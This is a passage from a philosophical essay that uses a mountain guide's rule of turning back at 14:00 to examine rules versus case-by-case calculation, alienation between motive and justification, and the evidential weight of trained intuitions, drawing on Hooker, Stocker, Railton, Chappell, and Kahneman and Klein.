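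Thorstad also wants people to pay more attention to how a choice was made. He describes a mother who borrows too much because paying for food, educating her children and keeping the lights on take up all her attention. She can't repay the loan, and her family loses its home. Someone who thinks people should bear the results of their irrational choices might say she has no complaint, since the loan was irrational. But someone who looks at how she decided will see that she used her limited attention as well as she could, and will think it unfair to leave her without a home.

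Thorstad argues that the woman's family can blame her for taking the loan, and that this shows taking it was irrational. This argument is doubtful because, although her family may well be angry, she did the best she could with the attention she had, which seems to be a good excuse. The case for level separation doesn't depend on this argument, since the hotel and bat-and-ball examples support it without anyone being to blame.

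Level separation removes the contradiction, but it leaves the guide with two verdicts. Usually she won't notice, because she hasn't done the calculation that would show her the act is irrational. If she has done it, she knows that the act required by the rule differs from the one with the highest expected value, and level separation alone doesn't settle which she should choose.

### Hooker's objection

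Hooker thinks this kind of separation causes trouble in ethics. He writes that nearly all consequentialists agree that people should make everyday moral decisions by following rules against lying, stealing and so on. But for act-consequentialists, who include act-utilitarians, these rules play no part in what makes an act right, which depends only on how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives.

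Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you. The truth will annoy her and cause tension between you, while a lie would almost certainly go undetected, so the lie has the higher expected value. You follow the rule against lying and tell the truth. According to the act-consequentialist, you decided as you should have, but what you did was wrong.

Act-consequentialists reply, as Bales did, that how to decide and what makes an act right are different questions with different answers. Whether people should blame you is a third question, and they usually answer that people should if it would do the most good. Hooker grants that these answers are consistent but finds them "extremely counterintuitive" together. They imply that it could be appropriate to blame someone who followed the recommended procedure and did the right thing, if the blame had good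 effects. He holds that people deserve blame only if they did something wrong and had no excuse.

An act-consequentialist could accept that principle and add that following a good procedure is itself an excuse. Hooker mentions this possibility without arguing against it, and it seems a natural thing to say about the guide. McElwee's *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (2019) offers another way to keep the theory of right acts while dropping the usual account of blame. He doubts that consequentialism applies to rules, motives and character traits as directly as it does to acts. He finds consequentialist judgments of them most plausible when they are about reasons for action, whereas other ethical concepts are about what people have reason to feel. On his view, calling a cautious disposition good can sensibly mean that there is reason to cultivate it, which is all that the argument for caution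 needs. If blame is a feeling that someone can deserve, the benefits of blaming the guide don't settle whether the guide deserves it.

### Letting the rules decide what is right

Hooker's own solution is rule-consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread acceptance, as part of people's motives and habits, would have the greatest expected value. The rule against lying then both helps you decide to tell your boss the truth and makes it right to do so. The code has to be fairly short and simple, because the burden of teaching people long, complicated or very demanding rules would outweigh the benefits. It includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the others when, for instance, only a lie would save a life.

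Rule-consequentialism gives everyone the same code, while act-consequentialism recommends to each person the procedure that works best for them. An act-consequentialist could tell a guide with very good judgment to calculate and one with poor judgment to always turn back. A rule-consequentialist might tell both to always turn back, because if guides could exempt themselves for good judgment, too many with poor judgment would do so.

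Critics call rule-consequentialism incoherent. If consequences are what matter, they ask, why follow a rule when breaking it would have better consequences? Hooker answers that a person can arrive at the theory without starting from a commitment to produce the best consequences. He accepts it because he thinks it fits people's considered moral beliefs better than any other theory that rests on an impartial principle.

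This may be a good defence of a moral theory, but the guide can't use it, because her argument for caution did start from consequences. If she said that turning back on a good afternoon was right simply because the best rule required it, she would be giving up the standard by which she chose the rule.

The guide's rule also avoids an objection to rule-consequentialism. Suppose the best moral code requires everyone to make a sacrifice for the environment, and nobody else does. Following the rule would then burden one person and achieve nothing. Derek Parfit answered that the best rules have to work at different levels of acceptance, so they would include one against making sacrifices that do no good. The guide needs no such clause, because turning back on a dangerous afternoon protects her party whether or not anyone else turns back. Her rule therefore differs from the rules that rule-consequentialism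 suits, whose benefits depend on many people sharing them.

### A good rule and a bad result

A good rule can have a bad result through bad luck. Suppose the guide turns back on an ordinary late day and a falling rock kills a client on the way down, though it would have missed the party if they had gone on. She did the right thing if acts are judged by expected value, because nobody could have foreseen the rock, but the wrong thing if they are judged by actual consequences. Hare's archangel would have known about the rock, so by Hare's standard she acted wrongly but rationally.

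A rule can also lead to a bad result when it doesn't suit the day's conditions. Suppose the snow is firm, the weather is settled, the added risk is only 0.2%, and the party would have come down safely. The guide turns back at 14:00 anyway, and a client who saved for years to make the climb goes home without reaching the summit.

| View | Turning back that afternoon | Relying on the rule |
|---|---|---|
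| Hare | Wrong, because the archangel would have gone on | Rational |
| Pettit and Brennan | Not the best act available | Justified if calculating would destroy more good than it gained |
| Agrawal and Danks | Falls short of what is right | Rational if thinking again was likely to cost more than it gained |
| Thorstad | Irrational | Rational if no other way of deciding had a higher expected value |
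| Act-consequentialism | Wrong | Right if no other procedure would do more good |
| Rule-consequentialism | Right if the best shared code requires it | Right for the same reason |

All of these views can approve of the guide's reliance on her rule. They disagree mainly about whether turning back that afternoon was right, which affects what she can say to the client. A rule-consequentialist would tell him that it was. On Hare's view, she could admit that they should have gone on and still tell him that she will turn back at 14:00 next time. She would also have a reason to spend part of the winter looking for a quick snow test that she could use to identify safe afternoons.

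## Is anything lost when motive and justification come apart?

The disappointed client may mind the guide's verdict less than how she reached it, by looking at her watch and acting on a trained unease. Stocker argued in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976) that a life is defective when what moves a person differs from what they think valuable. His paper is the main source of the objection that a trained habit is alienating.

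Stocker thought that in a good life, people value what moves them and are moved by what they value. He called the lack of this harmony a "malady of the spirit", or moral schizophrenia, by which he meant ordinary troubles such as guilt, indecision and self-deception, not the psychiatric illness.

Stocker first applied the idea to egoists who care only about their own pleasure. Love is a great source of pleasure, so they have good reason to want it. But loving someone involves acting for that person's sake, which egoists never do if they do everything for their own pleasure. They can have the love that egoism recommends only if they stop being moved by egoism. Stocker thought utilitarians were in the same position. If they care for someone only as a source of general happiness, anyone else who produced as much happiness would do equally well.

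His best-known example is a hospital visit. You are recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith comes to see you again. You thank him warmly for crossing town to cheer you up. He protests that he only tries to do his duty. You take this for modesty at first, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

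Smith's visit may have done you good, and he had a respectable reason for making it, but you wanted him to come because of you.

### Does it matter why someone turns back?

Stocker did not claim that harmony always matters. A driver's motives for changing a flat tyre make little difference to getting back on the road, and someone can feed the sick well from almost any motive. He even thought harmony could be bad. The world would have been better if Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, had not been moved to do what he thought he should.

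The guide's motive for turning back from a summit matters mostly as a means of getting people down, whereas a friend's motive for visiting is part of what makes the visit valuable. On an ordinary late day, turning back avoids an expected loss of 3 units whether she acts from affection for her clients, unease about the hour or fear of losing her licence. Stocker's argument therefore doesn't show that her cautious acts are worth less when her motive differs from their justification.

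A gap between a guide's motive and her justification may still show something about her life. Stocker asked what sort of life a person would lead if they met all their obligations but hardly ever wanted to. A guide who spends twenty years turning back at 14:00 while longing to go on is safe but at odds with herself. That is a reason to train her desires as well as her behaviour, if she can, so that by early afternoon she wants to head down.

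Her motives also affect what we should think of her character. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, a paper in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, argues that good consequences make a disposition worth encouraging, but that a person has a virtue only if they are moved by some of the reasons it is worth encouraging. On this view, someone who is honest with customers for profit but would never harm them for it is "non-vicious", which is permissible but not especially admirable. Someone who would harm people whenever it was profitable, but by luck is never in a position where it is, has a vice that stays hidden.

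By this standard, a guide who turns back only to protect her reputation is non-vicious as long as she wouldn't also risk a client's life to protect it. To be virtuous, she must be moved at least partly by the possibility of someone getting hurt. She doesn't need to think about expected value on the ridge. She can use her watch to know when to turn back, and be willing to do it because she cares about her clients.

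### One thought too many

The English philosopher Bernard Williams raised two related objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. In his most famous example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams argued that the man has "one thought too many" if he is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, because she might reasonably have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to move him.

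Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that Williams's phrase "one thought too many" is misleading, because Williams was objecting to a particular kind of thought, not to the number of thoughts. Whether a thought is out of place depends on what the other person can reasonably expect. If a client slips and the guide considers whether holding the rope would be good policy before she holds it, the client would be right to be appalled. But a client who asks why the party is going down is unlikely to be hurt to learn that going on would add a 3% risk of disaster, and he might be more upset if the guide had never considered that risk.

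Williams's other objection is that a person would struggle to hold a disposition sincerely while seeing it as a device. He raised it against Hare's two levels of moral thinking. Hare wanted people to feel strongly that lying is wrong and also to recognize, when they reflect calmly, that the feeling is useful. Williams thought this combination would be unstable under reflection, since a person who feels that lying is bad in itself can't easily step outside the feeling, value it only for its results, and then return to it at full strength. In a reply that Woodcock quotes, Hare wrote, "I cannot understand why Williams makes such heavy weather" of it.

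Williams's objection is more plausible for honesty than for caution. An honest person usually thinks there is something wrong with a lie even when it does no harm, and a theory that values honesty only for its results contradicts her. The guide objects to standing on a ridge at 14:20 only because of what might happen there. Her unease and her calculation concern the same danger, so she can learn that the unease is a device without giving up any belief that goes with it.

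She does face a practical version of the problem, because at 14:00 she can dismiss her unease as "only my training." But the origin of the feeling has no bearing on how dangerous the slope is, and unease that comes from training can still warn her of danger, as a smoke alarm does.

### Government House

Williams criticized theories in which some people know the justification and others just follow the rules. He called them "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residence of a colonial governor. The officials know that only consequences matter, but they encourage the population to believe that certain acts are simply wrong, because people behave better that way. Sidgwick had come close to endorsing such an arrangement when he allowed that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

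Stocker used the following example to make a point about inquiry, but it also shows what other people lose when someone's motive and justification differ. A man locked up in a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist answers, "Very soon." The patient then finds out that the psychiatrist tells patients whatever he thinks it would be good for them to believe. The patient might learn to work out the truth from the psychiatrist's medical theories, but he can no longer just ask a question and rely on the answer.

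When a person trains a habit in herself, she is both the governor and the governed. The guide makes the rule at home in the evening and later obeys it on the ridge. This removes most of what is objectionable about Government House. Nobody has lied to her, and she remembers why she made the rule and can repeal it next winter. She also bears many of the rule's burdens and enjoys many of its benefits, whereas someone who governs others can live comfortably whatever the rules do to them. She still has to make the rule without knowing what the snow will be like on the day, but that is an ordinary drawback of deciding in advance and involves no disrespect.

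The charge applies again once other people are involved. Suppose the head of a guiding company wants his trainees to turn back on time, so he tells them that the slope nearly always avalanches after 14:00, though he knows the real figure is 3%. They may well be safer for believing him, but he has treated them as the psychiatrist treated his patient, and the first trainee who looks up the records will have no reason to trust his other rules. He could have told them the true figure and explained why people on ridges tend to underestimate it.

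### Juan's marriage

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) gives the most developed answer to these objections. It compares two husbands. John takes great care of his wife Anne. Asked why, he says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt by this, because his explanation hardly mentions her. Juan, asked the same question, says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. Only when a friend presses him about needier people does he add that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs.

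Juan's motives meet Railton's counterfactual condition. He doesn't ordinarily act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist has such motives. Because he isn't committed to any particular method of deciding, he can acquire whatever motives and habits do the most good.

To show that people can do this without deceiving themselves, Railton described a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional advises him to care more about the play itself. He works at this, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and wins more often. He would have given up the attempt if his results had got worse. He has never hidden from himself that he wants to win, but he doesn't think about it while he is playing.

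Railton's other examples are closer to the guide's case. One is a person who trains himself to act quickly in emergencies, knowing that he will sometimes do worse than if he had stopped to think. Another is a timid employee who deserves a raise but knows that if he deliberates about asking for one, he will lose his nerve. Deliberating on the ridge is liable to make the guide too bold rather than too timid, but she has the same reason to avoid it.

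Railton also doubted that alienation is always bad. Strong affection can make a parent favour one child or a husband overprotect his wife, and some distance from the feeling then helps them see what the other person needs. If the guide is fond of the client who saved for years, a cautious habit that her fondness can't easily override may be good for him.

### Would she drop the habit too easily?

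A habit might seem weak if its holder would give it up under certain conditions. If the guide would stop turning back at 14:00 once the habit no longer did any good, a pleading client would only have to persuade her that it does no good today.

Whether this happens depends on what the condition applies to. Railton imagined a married couple, Juan and Linda, who work in different cities and meet every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. He knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton concluded that the trip is the wrong act but that Juan may still have the right character, because a husband who would have stayed at home might have become more cynical and done less good over his life. Juan's condition applies to his whole way of life, so he can make this trip without violating it.

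The guide should likewise attach her condition to the habit, so that she would give it up if it stopped being worthwhile. If her condition were instead to go on any day that was safe, she would have to calculate case by case, which brings back all the errors the habit was meant to prevent.

Suppose she has 20 late days a season, all ordinary until someone fixes a rope that cuts the added risk from 3% to 0.2%. Going on is then worth +0.8 units a day. If she reviews her habit only in winter and the rope goes up in mid-season, she turns back unnecessarily on 10 days, a one-time loss of 8 units. If she tests the habit on the ridge every day and wrongly goes on one time in five, losing 2 units each time, she loses an average of 8 units in every full season before the rope appears. Daily testing would be better only if conditions changed very often or she made far fewer mistakes.

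Railton admitted that nobody can be sure of meeting the counterfactual condition, because people lack the information. If the guide doesn't hear about the rope, she will keep turning back unnecessarily. The condition makes her willing to change the habit, but she also needs a way to find out when to change it, such as a fixed date for checking the records.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue, against Railton, that the problem arises from the consequentialist's standing dispositions, and not only from motives or purposes. On this view, a friend who would end the friendship if it stopped serving the general good is a different kind of friend, even if he never thinks of doing so. Railton's paper contains part of a reply, which is that nearly all commitments depend on something. Friends drift apart when one of them moves away or changes, and we don't conclude that the friendship was never real.

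The dispute about friendship is hard to settle, but the guide doesn't need it settled. Linda might have a complaint if Juan's devotion depended on the general good, but nobody is wronged if the guide's attachment to turning back at 14:00 depends on whether it protects anyone. The guide's clients should want it to depend on that, because a guide who would keep the rule whatever happened would care more about the rule than about them.

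### The burden of a divided mind

Woodcock takes a position between Stocker and his critics. He argues that separating motives from reasons is less disruptive than its alarming name suggests and does not refute the theories that require it. But he also thinks Stocker identified a real psychological difficulty, and that defenders of these theories have been complacent about it.

Woodcock notes that Stocker's own later work relies on conditions much like Railton's. In a 1981 article, Stocker returned to the hospital visit and allowed that a friend's actions could be subject to conditions that are not among his motives. It is therefore ironic that Railton's condition is often regarded as a cure for moral schizophrenia. Woodcock adds that virtue ethics also needs to separate motive from justification. A modest person does not act modestly in order to have the virtue, although a philosopher may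 cite the virtue's value to explain why it is worth having.

Woodcock locates the difficulty using two terms from Pettit and Brennan. A benefit is calculatively elusive if people can't get it by calculating directly and need an unreflective disposition to produce it. It is calculatively vulnerable if it disappears as soon as they monitor that disposition. Woodcock thinks elusive benefits create no special burden, since a person can simply act from the disposition, but vulnerable ones do, because the person has to keep a friendship within moral limits without constantly checking whether it is.

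The safety that a cautious habit provides is somewhat elusive, because a guide who calculates on the ridge achieves it less reliably. It isn't very vulnerable, though, because the party still gets down if she notices that she is turning back out of habit and recalls the reason for the habit. Monitoring does harm only if it leads her to reconsider. The burden that Woodcock finds in friendship should therefore be lighter here, although it will be heavier for people who find it hard to think about a rule without reconsidering it.

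Pettit's idea of triggers, which Woodcock also discusses, is one way to reduce the burden. The person reasons about consequences only when a situation crosses some threshold. The guide might choose an injured climber or a newly fixed rope as her triggers. A pleading client or a beautiful afternoon would be a bad trigger, because these are the usual causes of her mistakes.

### Trust in people who don't calculate

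A person might also gain by not acting from the calculation, if other people trusted them more for it. Hooker's remarks about promises suggest this, and it could be true of a cautious habit too.

Suppose two guides turn back at 14:00 and get their parties down. The first studies the summit for ten minutes, then says it isn't worth the risk. The second looks at her watch and starts down. A nervous client choosing a guide for next year might well prefer the second, because the first could easily have decided to continue.

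This client values being able to predict the guide, and a bad rule can make her as predictable as a good one. An ambitious client might put the same trust in a guide known never to turn back, however late it was. If clients do trust a guide who never reopens the question at 14:00, their trust is a further benefit of her rule, but it gives her no reason to choose 14:00 over 15:00.

### Habits that hide their purpose

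The guide's disposition is transparent, because it still works when she can explain why she turns back, even while she is doing it. Other dispositions are self-concealing, because they work only if the person forgets or never knew what they are for.

If she sets her watch 20 minutes fast to make herself turn back earlier, she is using a self-concealing device. As long as she forgets what she did, she will turn back at 13:40. Once she remembers, she will subtract the 20 minutes and turn back at 14:00 as before. But while she forgets, she will also make her radio call 20 minutes early, when nobody is listening.

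False beliefs do more damage. If she persuades herself that going on after 14:00 carries a 30% risk instead of 3%, she will turn back. But suppose she then sees an injured climber just above her, whose rescue would be worth 10 units. Going up is worth 10 − 3 = +7 at the true risk but 10 − 30 = −20 at the risk she believes in, so she leaves the climber there. The false belief affects every decision that depends on the danger, including those she never meant to change.

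Stocker thought indirect strategies in personal life would have to be hidden from the person using them. He pictured an egoist who makes it his policy to forget his egoism so he can love other people. To know whether the policy was working, the egoist would need a mental alarm clock to wake him now and then from his transformation. Stocker conceded this might be possible, but thought it hardly an ideal life. It is hard enough, he wrote, to hide part of one's personality from other people, let alone from other parts of oneself.

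A self-concealing disposition also has trouble meeting Railton's condition, because a person who has forgotten what a habit is for can't tell when it has stopped serving that purpose. Railton accepted that such dispositions might sometimes be the best ones available. If a demon punished humanity whenever people did not follow a Kantian morality, he said, consequentialists would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. He rejected the requirement that people must always be able to announce a true moral theory publicly without violating it, because this would exempt promoting a theory from judgment by its consequences. Derek Parfit's cases of rational irrationality lead to similar conclusions. The argument for a cautious habit doesn't depend on accepting any of these conclusions, because the guide faces no such punishment.

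Some habits require people to put the purpose of the habit out of mind while they act, but not to forget it. Railton mentioned a tightrope walker who knows that he must not reflect on the value of concentration while he is on the rope. He can still explain why when he is on the ground. If the guide finds that thinking about percentages at 14:00 tempts her to dispute them, she can likewise wait until she is at the hut to think about the reasons for her caution.

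## Does a cautious intuition add evidence to the analysis behind it?

Back at the hut, the guide can give two reasons for having turned back. She had worked out beforehand that going on late was a bad bet, and at 14:00 it felt like one. A critic may object that a cautious habit is redundant. If the analysis supports turning back, the feeling adds nothing to it, and if the analysis supports going on, the feeling is no reason to ignore the analysis.

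Cautious advice can look just as empty. One reader of Schubert and Garfinkel's essay "Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value" complained that the title was close to a tautology and so hard to disagree with. The complaint is partly fair, because a step that is hard to undo obviously makes the alternatives less available. Readers also can't learn from the title how much a particular option is worth. The same reader wanted more concrete research and less conceptual analysis. Similarly, a mountain guide would learn more from an avalanche record than from hearing again that falls are permanent, although she may still need the reminder.

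An intuition that comes entirely from an earlier analysis adds no evidence to it, but can still affect what the reasoner does. The objection that the intuition "adds nothing" is therefore right only about evidence. Suppose a traveller looks up her train home, writes "17:40" on a slip of paper and puts it in her pocket. The slip is no further evidence that the train leaves at 17:40, because if the timetable was out of date, the slip is wrong too. But it may still get her to the station on time.

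### A calculation corrected for its own mistakes

The guide's intuition seems most useful when a calculation on the ridge favours going on, because the intuition then inclines her to turn back. Chappell would say that even here the guide needs no separate source of caution, because a calculation that accounts for its own unreliability will usually give the same answer as the rule.

His argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. An accountant who finds ten mistakes in the returns she prepared last month has reason to trust this month's less, even though she has learned nothing specific about them.

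Suppose 20 of the guide's next 1,000 late days are true exceptions, on which the slope adds no risk and going on gains the full 1 unit. On the other 980, going on loses 2 units, as before. She does a fresh calculation each afternoon, and it favours going on for 90% of the exceptions and 10% of the ordinary days.

| | Exceptions | Ordinary late days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 20 | 980 |
| Days on which her calculation favours going on | 18 | 98 |
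| Result of going on, per day | +1 | −2 |
| Total if she goes on whenever it favours doing so | +18 | −196 |

Following her calculation loses 178 units, while always turning back loses nothing. She judges nine out of ten days of each kind correctly, but ordinary days outnumber exceptions by 49 to 1, so most days that look like exceptions are ordinary. Of the 116 days on which she would go on, only 18, or about 16%, are exceptions. When her first calculation favours going on, doing so is therefore worth about −1.5 units on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 2).

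Going on would be worthwhile only if the chance of an exception were above two in three. To reach that while still recognizing 18 exceptions, she would have to misjudge fewer than 9 of the 980 ordinary days. If her accuracy stayed the same, exceptions would have to make up more than about 18% of her late days.

Chappell compares people who make this correction to archers who allow for the wind. The archers aim to one side in order to hit the target, and a master does this without thinking. Chappell therefore denies that following reliable rules makes someone a rule utilitarian.

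The correction also narrows the gap that Thorstad's level separation left between a rational rule and an irrational act. If expected value accounts for everything the guide knows, including her error rate, then turning back on one of those 116 days both follows the rule and has the highest expected value. Following the rule fails to maximize expected value only if going on still looks better after the correction.

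A reader asked why someone who follows reliable rules should pretend to be maximizing utility. Chappell replied that two people can use the same decision procedure for different reasons, one because they care about the rules themselves and the other because the rules work.

A harder objection, from another reader, is that the argument breaks down when the possible gain is enormous, as it is for people who think they could help prevent human extinction. The reader suspected that some of them would still endorse stealing money for the work. Allowing for the guide's errors reduces the chance that she is right to 16%, but it doesn't limit how much she would gain if she were. If going on gained more than about 11 units on an exceptional day, the corrected calculation would favour it. The optimizer's curse suggests that estimates of enormous gains are especially likely to be wrong, which partly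 answers the objection, but their reliability may not fall as fast as the promised gain rises.

The correction also requires the guide to know how often she is wrong. If she thought she misjudged only 0.5% of ordinary days, she would put the chance of an exception at 79% and go on. An overconfident guide is likely to underestimate how often she is wrong, so a habit can still protect her even though the correct calculation would make it unnecessary.

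There is some evidence that a copy of a person's judgment can improve on the original without containing any new information. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. A model always gives the same answer for the same test results, while a person often doesn't. A guide's rule could likewise help her apply her own views consistently, but it would also preserve any mistake she makes consistently, such as forgetting about rockfall.

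### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the guide has trained herself to feel uneasy at 14:00, and she now feels it every late day. The feeling can't help her tell exceptions from ordinary days, because she has it on both. If the chance of an exception is 16% before she notices the feeling, it is still 16% afterward. If she lowers that estimate because she treats her unease as support for her analysis, she is counting the analysis twice.

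This mistake does no harm on a day when she should turn back anyway. But suppose a reliable snow test raises the chance of an exception to 80%, even after she allows for how rare exceptions are. Going on is now worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4. If she treats her unease as if it were four times as likely on an ordinary day as on an exceptional one, she will lower the 80% to 50%. Going on then seems worth −0.5, and she turns back when she should go on.

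Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they are independent. The next table shows the results if the guide goes on only when her calculation and certain intuitions all favour going on. Each independent intuition is as accurate as the calculation, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the calculation or of other intuitions.

| What favours going on | Exceptions | Ordinary days | Chance of an exception | Result of going on |
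|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation alone | 18 | 98 | 16% | −178 |
| Calculation and an intuition that copies it | 18 | 98 | 16% | −178 |
| Calculation and one independent intuition | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | −3.4 |
| Calculation and two independent intuitions | 14.6 | 1.0 | 94% | +12.6 |

An intuition that copies the calculation adds no evidence to it. An independent intuition is very informative here, although one alone is not quite enough to justify going ahead.

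People are bad at noticing when an intuition only repeats the analysis behind it. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence tends to make people overconfident. A feeling that comes from an analysis will naturally fit it very well.

A trained feeling can still carry information when it differs from what was trained. If the guide's unease always starts at 14:00 but today starts at 13:20, she may have noticed something without realizing it, such as a hollow sound under the snow. She should stop and look around. If she finds nothing, how much weight the feeling deserves depends on how she learned it.

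### Intuitions that come from experience

Some intuitions contain information that no explicit analysis has included. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who dismissed the nurses' judgment because they couldn't explain it would have ignored good evidence.

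Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails, and Klein had studied firefighters and others who use it well, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Stock traders also have plenty of practice, but if public information could reliably predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

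*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) distinguishes kind learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, involves an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

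The guide's caution distorts her feedback in a different way. Hogarth points out that taking one action can keep a person from learning the outcome of another. If she always turns back, she never finds out whether the slope would have held. She would also learn slowly by going on, since with a 3% risk nothing goes wrong on most days.

She may still have good intuitions about other things. Each climb gives her several chances to guess how long a client will take to reach the next ledge, and she soon learns whether she was right. Her feeling that a client is more tired than he looks could therefore be evidence, even if her feelings about avalanches are not. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have this kind of mixed expertise. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

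An intuition can also reveal a mistake in a calculation. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects a grocery bill of about $100 and hears the clerk announce $2,376.53. The shopper hasn't added up the prices, but the cart looks about as full as usual, so the clerk has probably misplaced a decimal point. The intuition is useful because it uses different information from the calculation and goes wrong in different ways. Hogarth cites the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's view that intuitive estimates are seldom exactly right but, unless systematically biased, seldom wildly wrong, while a small slip in an analysis can produce a huge error.

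The guide could make a similar mistake. If she writes 0.3% instead of 3% while planning at home, going on late comes out at +0.7, and she would adopt a rule of going on. If that rule strikes her as mad, she has a good reason to check her figures. But the check works only if the intuition existed before the analysis. If she had spent a season training herself to follow the mistaken rule, going on late would feel normal.

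The guide can't tell these cases apart by introspection. Hogarth notes that many responses people first learn deliberately later become automatic, and he thinks people underestimate how often this happens with thinking as well as with physical skills. According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels no different from one produced by a poor shortcut. So the guide has to ask where she could have learned hers.

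### What tradition can add

Traditions can also supply information from outside a person's own analysis. The writer G. K. Chesterton argued that someone who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it should find out why it is there before taking it down. The same could apply to the valley custom of turning back at 14:00, which may reflect rockfall that a newcomer has never seen.

How much this should change the newcomer's mind depends on why such customs exist. Suppose she puts the chance of a hidden afternoon danger at 10%. Suppose also that 80% of valleys with such a danger have a custom of turning back early, and that 30% of valleys without one have it too, because guides like to be home for dinner. Learning of the custom should then raise her estimate to about 23%. If every valley copied the custom from the same climbing manual, her estimate should stay at 10%. It should also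 stay at 10% if she has already allowed for the custom by choosing 14:00, since otherwise she would count the custom twice.

In *On green*, Carlsmith discusses this kind of deference as part of a wider attitude of respect for nature, tradition and limits. People who value knowledge often interpret this attitude as a warning against acting with too little knowledge, because the system they are trying to improve may be too complicated for them to understand, and there may be reasons for the way things are that they can't see. He finds some wisdom in this, but thinks the attitude often makes people too modest in their hopes for the future and too reverent toward the status quo.

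One of Carlsmith's examples is a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's fiction who teaches that nobody should change even a pebble until they know what good and evil will follow. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything, including medicine. Carlsmith also discusses a reply to this outlook from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a character says that wizards talk about balance only when they don't want to bother helping anyone. The accusation raises a problem for treating tradition as evidence. A custom may have survived because it suits the people who maintain it, and then its age is little evidence that it protects anyone else.

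In a second essay, Carlsmith argues that humility about knowledge is a big part of this outlook but not all of it. He describes experiences in which the facts stay the same but their importance becomes vivid. These experiences feel more like a realization than a change of belief. If the guide meets a client's young daughter at the hut, the guide learns nothing about the slope but may better appreciate how bad an accident would be. Such an intuition bears on the size of the loss, not its probability. Carlsmith trusts these experiences deeply but admits that he has no settled account of what they reveal. They give the guide a reason to recheck the figure of 100 units, though they could also lead her to give too much weight to the client she met most recently.

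### Is an intuitive verdict a reason?

On one view, a strong intuition is never a reason for action in its own right, even if the nurses could be right before they could explain themselves. To judge "I should turn back" is only to judge that there are decisive reasons to turn back, so any support for turning back has to come from those reasons. A gambler reasons backwards if he feels strongly that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and concludes that he must have a good chance of winning. The guide makes the same mistake if she raises an honest estimate of the risk until the calculation agrees with her feeling.

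On this view, intuitive verdicts are still useful for discovering reasons. The guide can ask what might have prompted her feeling, such as the softening snow or a client who has stopped talking, and then judge each on its merits. If the snow is dangerous, she includes that danger in her assessment, and the feeling has no further role.

On this view, an unexplained feeling can also count as a prediction that there is a reason she hasn't found yet. Predictions deserve trust to the extent that similar ones have proved right. The nurses' intuitions deserve trust because test results later confirmed them. Many philosophical problems allow no such check. In Pascal's mugging, for instance, a stranger asks for a small payment in return for a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome. Most people feel sure that they shouldn't pay, though paying seems to have the higher expected value.

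Someone might respond by capping how valuable any outcome can be, because that gives the answer they want. Opponents of relying on verdicts say this repeats the gambler's mistake, and that the person should ask whether the cap is plausible in itself, for example whether turning the whole universe into a utopia really isn't a trillion times better than saving one life. The same question arises for anyone who rejects enormous promised gains simply because acting on them feels wrong.

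Many philosophers would reply by appealing to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Each can count against the other. Hooker's defence of rule-consequentialism uses much the same method. Supporters of the method can point out that people are often surer of a verdict than of any explanation of it. Nearly everyone is more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than that any particular moral theory is true, and would give up a theory that allowed it.

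The other side can answer that this example works because it draws attention to a reason the theory has neglected, the victim's suffering. So in practice both sides will often reject the same theories. They disagree when a careful search finds no reason but the verdict still seems right, because reflective equilibrium lets the verdict keep some weight. Verdicts are also hard to separate from reasons as neatly as the critics need. "It would be reckless to be up there at 14:20" is a verdict, but the word "reckless" also gives part of the reason for it.

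The guide can mostly avoid this argument, because accident records are evidence about whether her rule is a good one. Even under reflective equilibrium, she couldn't use her trained unease to support the rule, because if she trained the feeling to match the rule, checking one against the other tests nothing.

### Biased beliefs or cautious actions?

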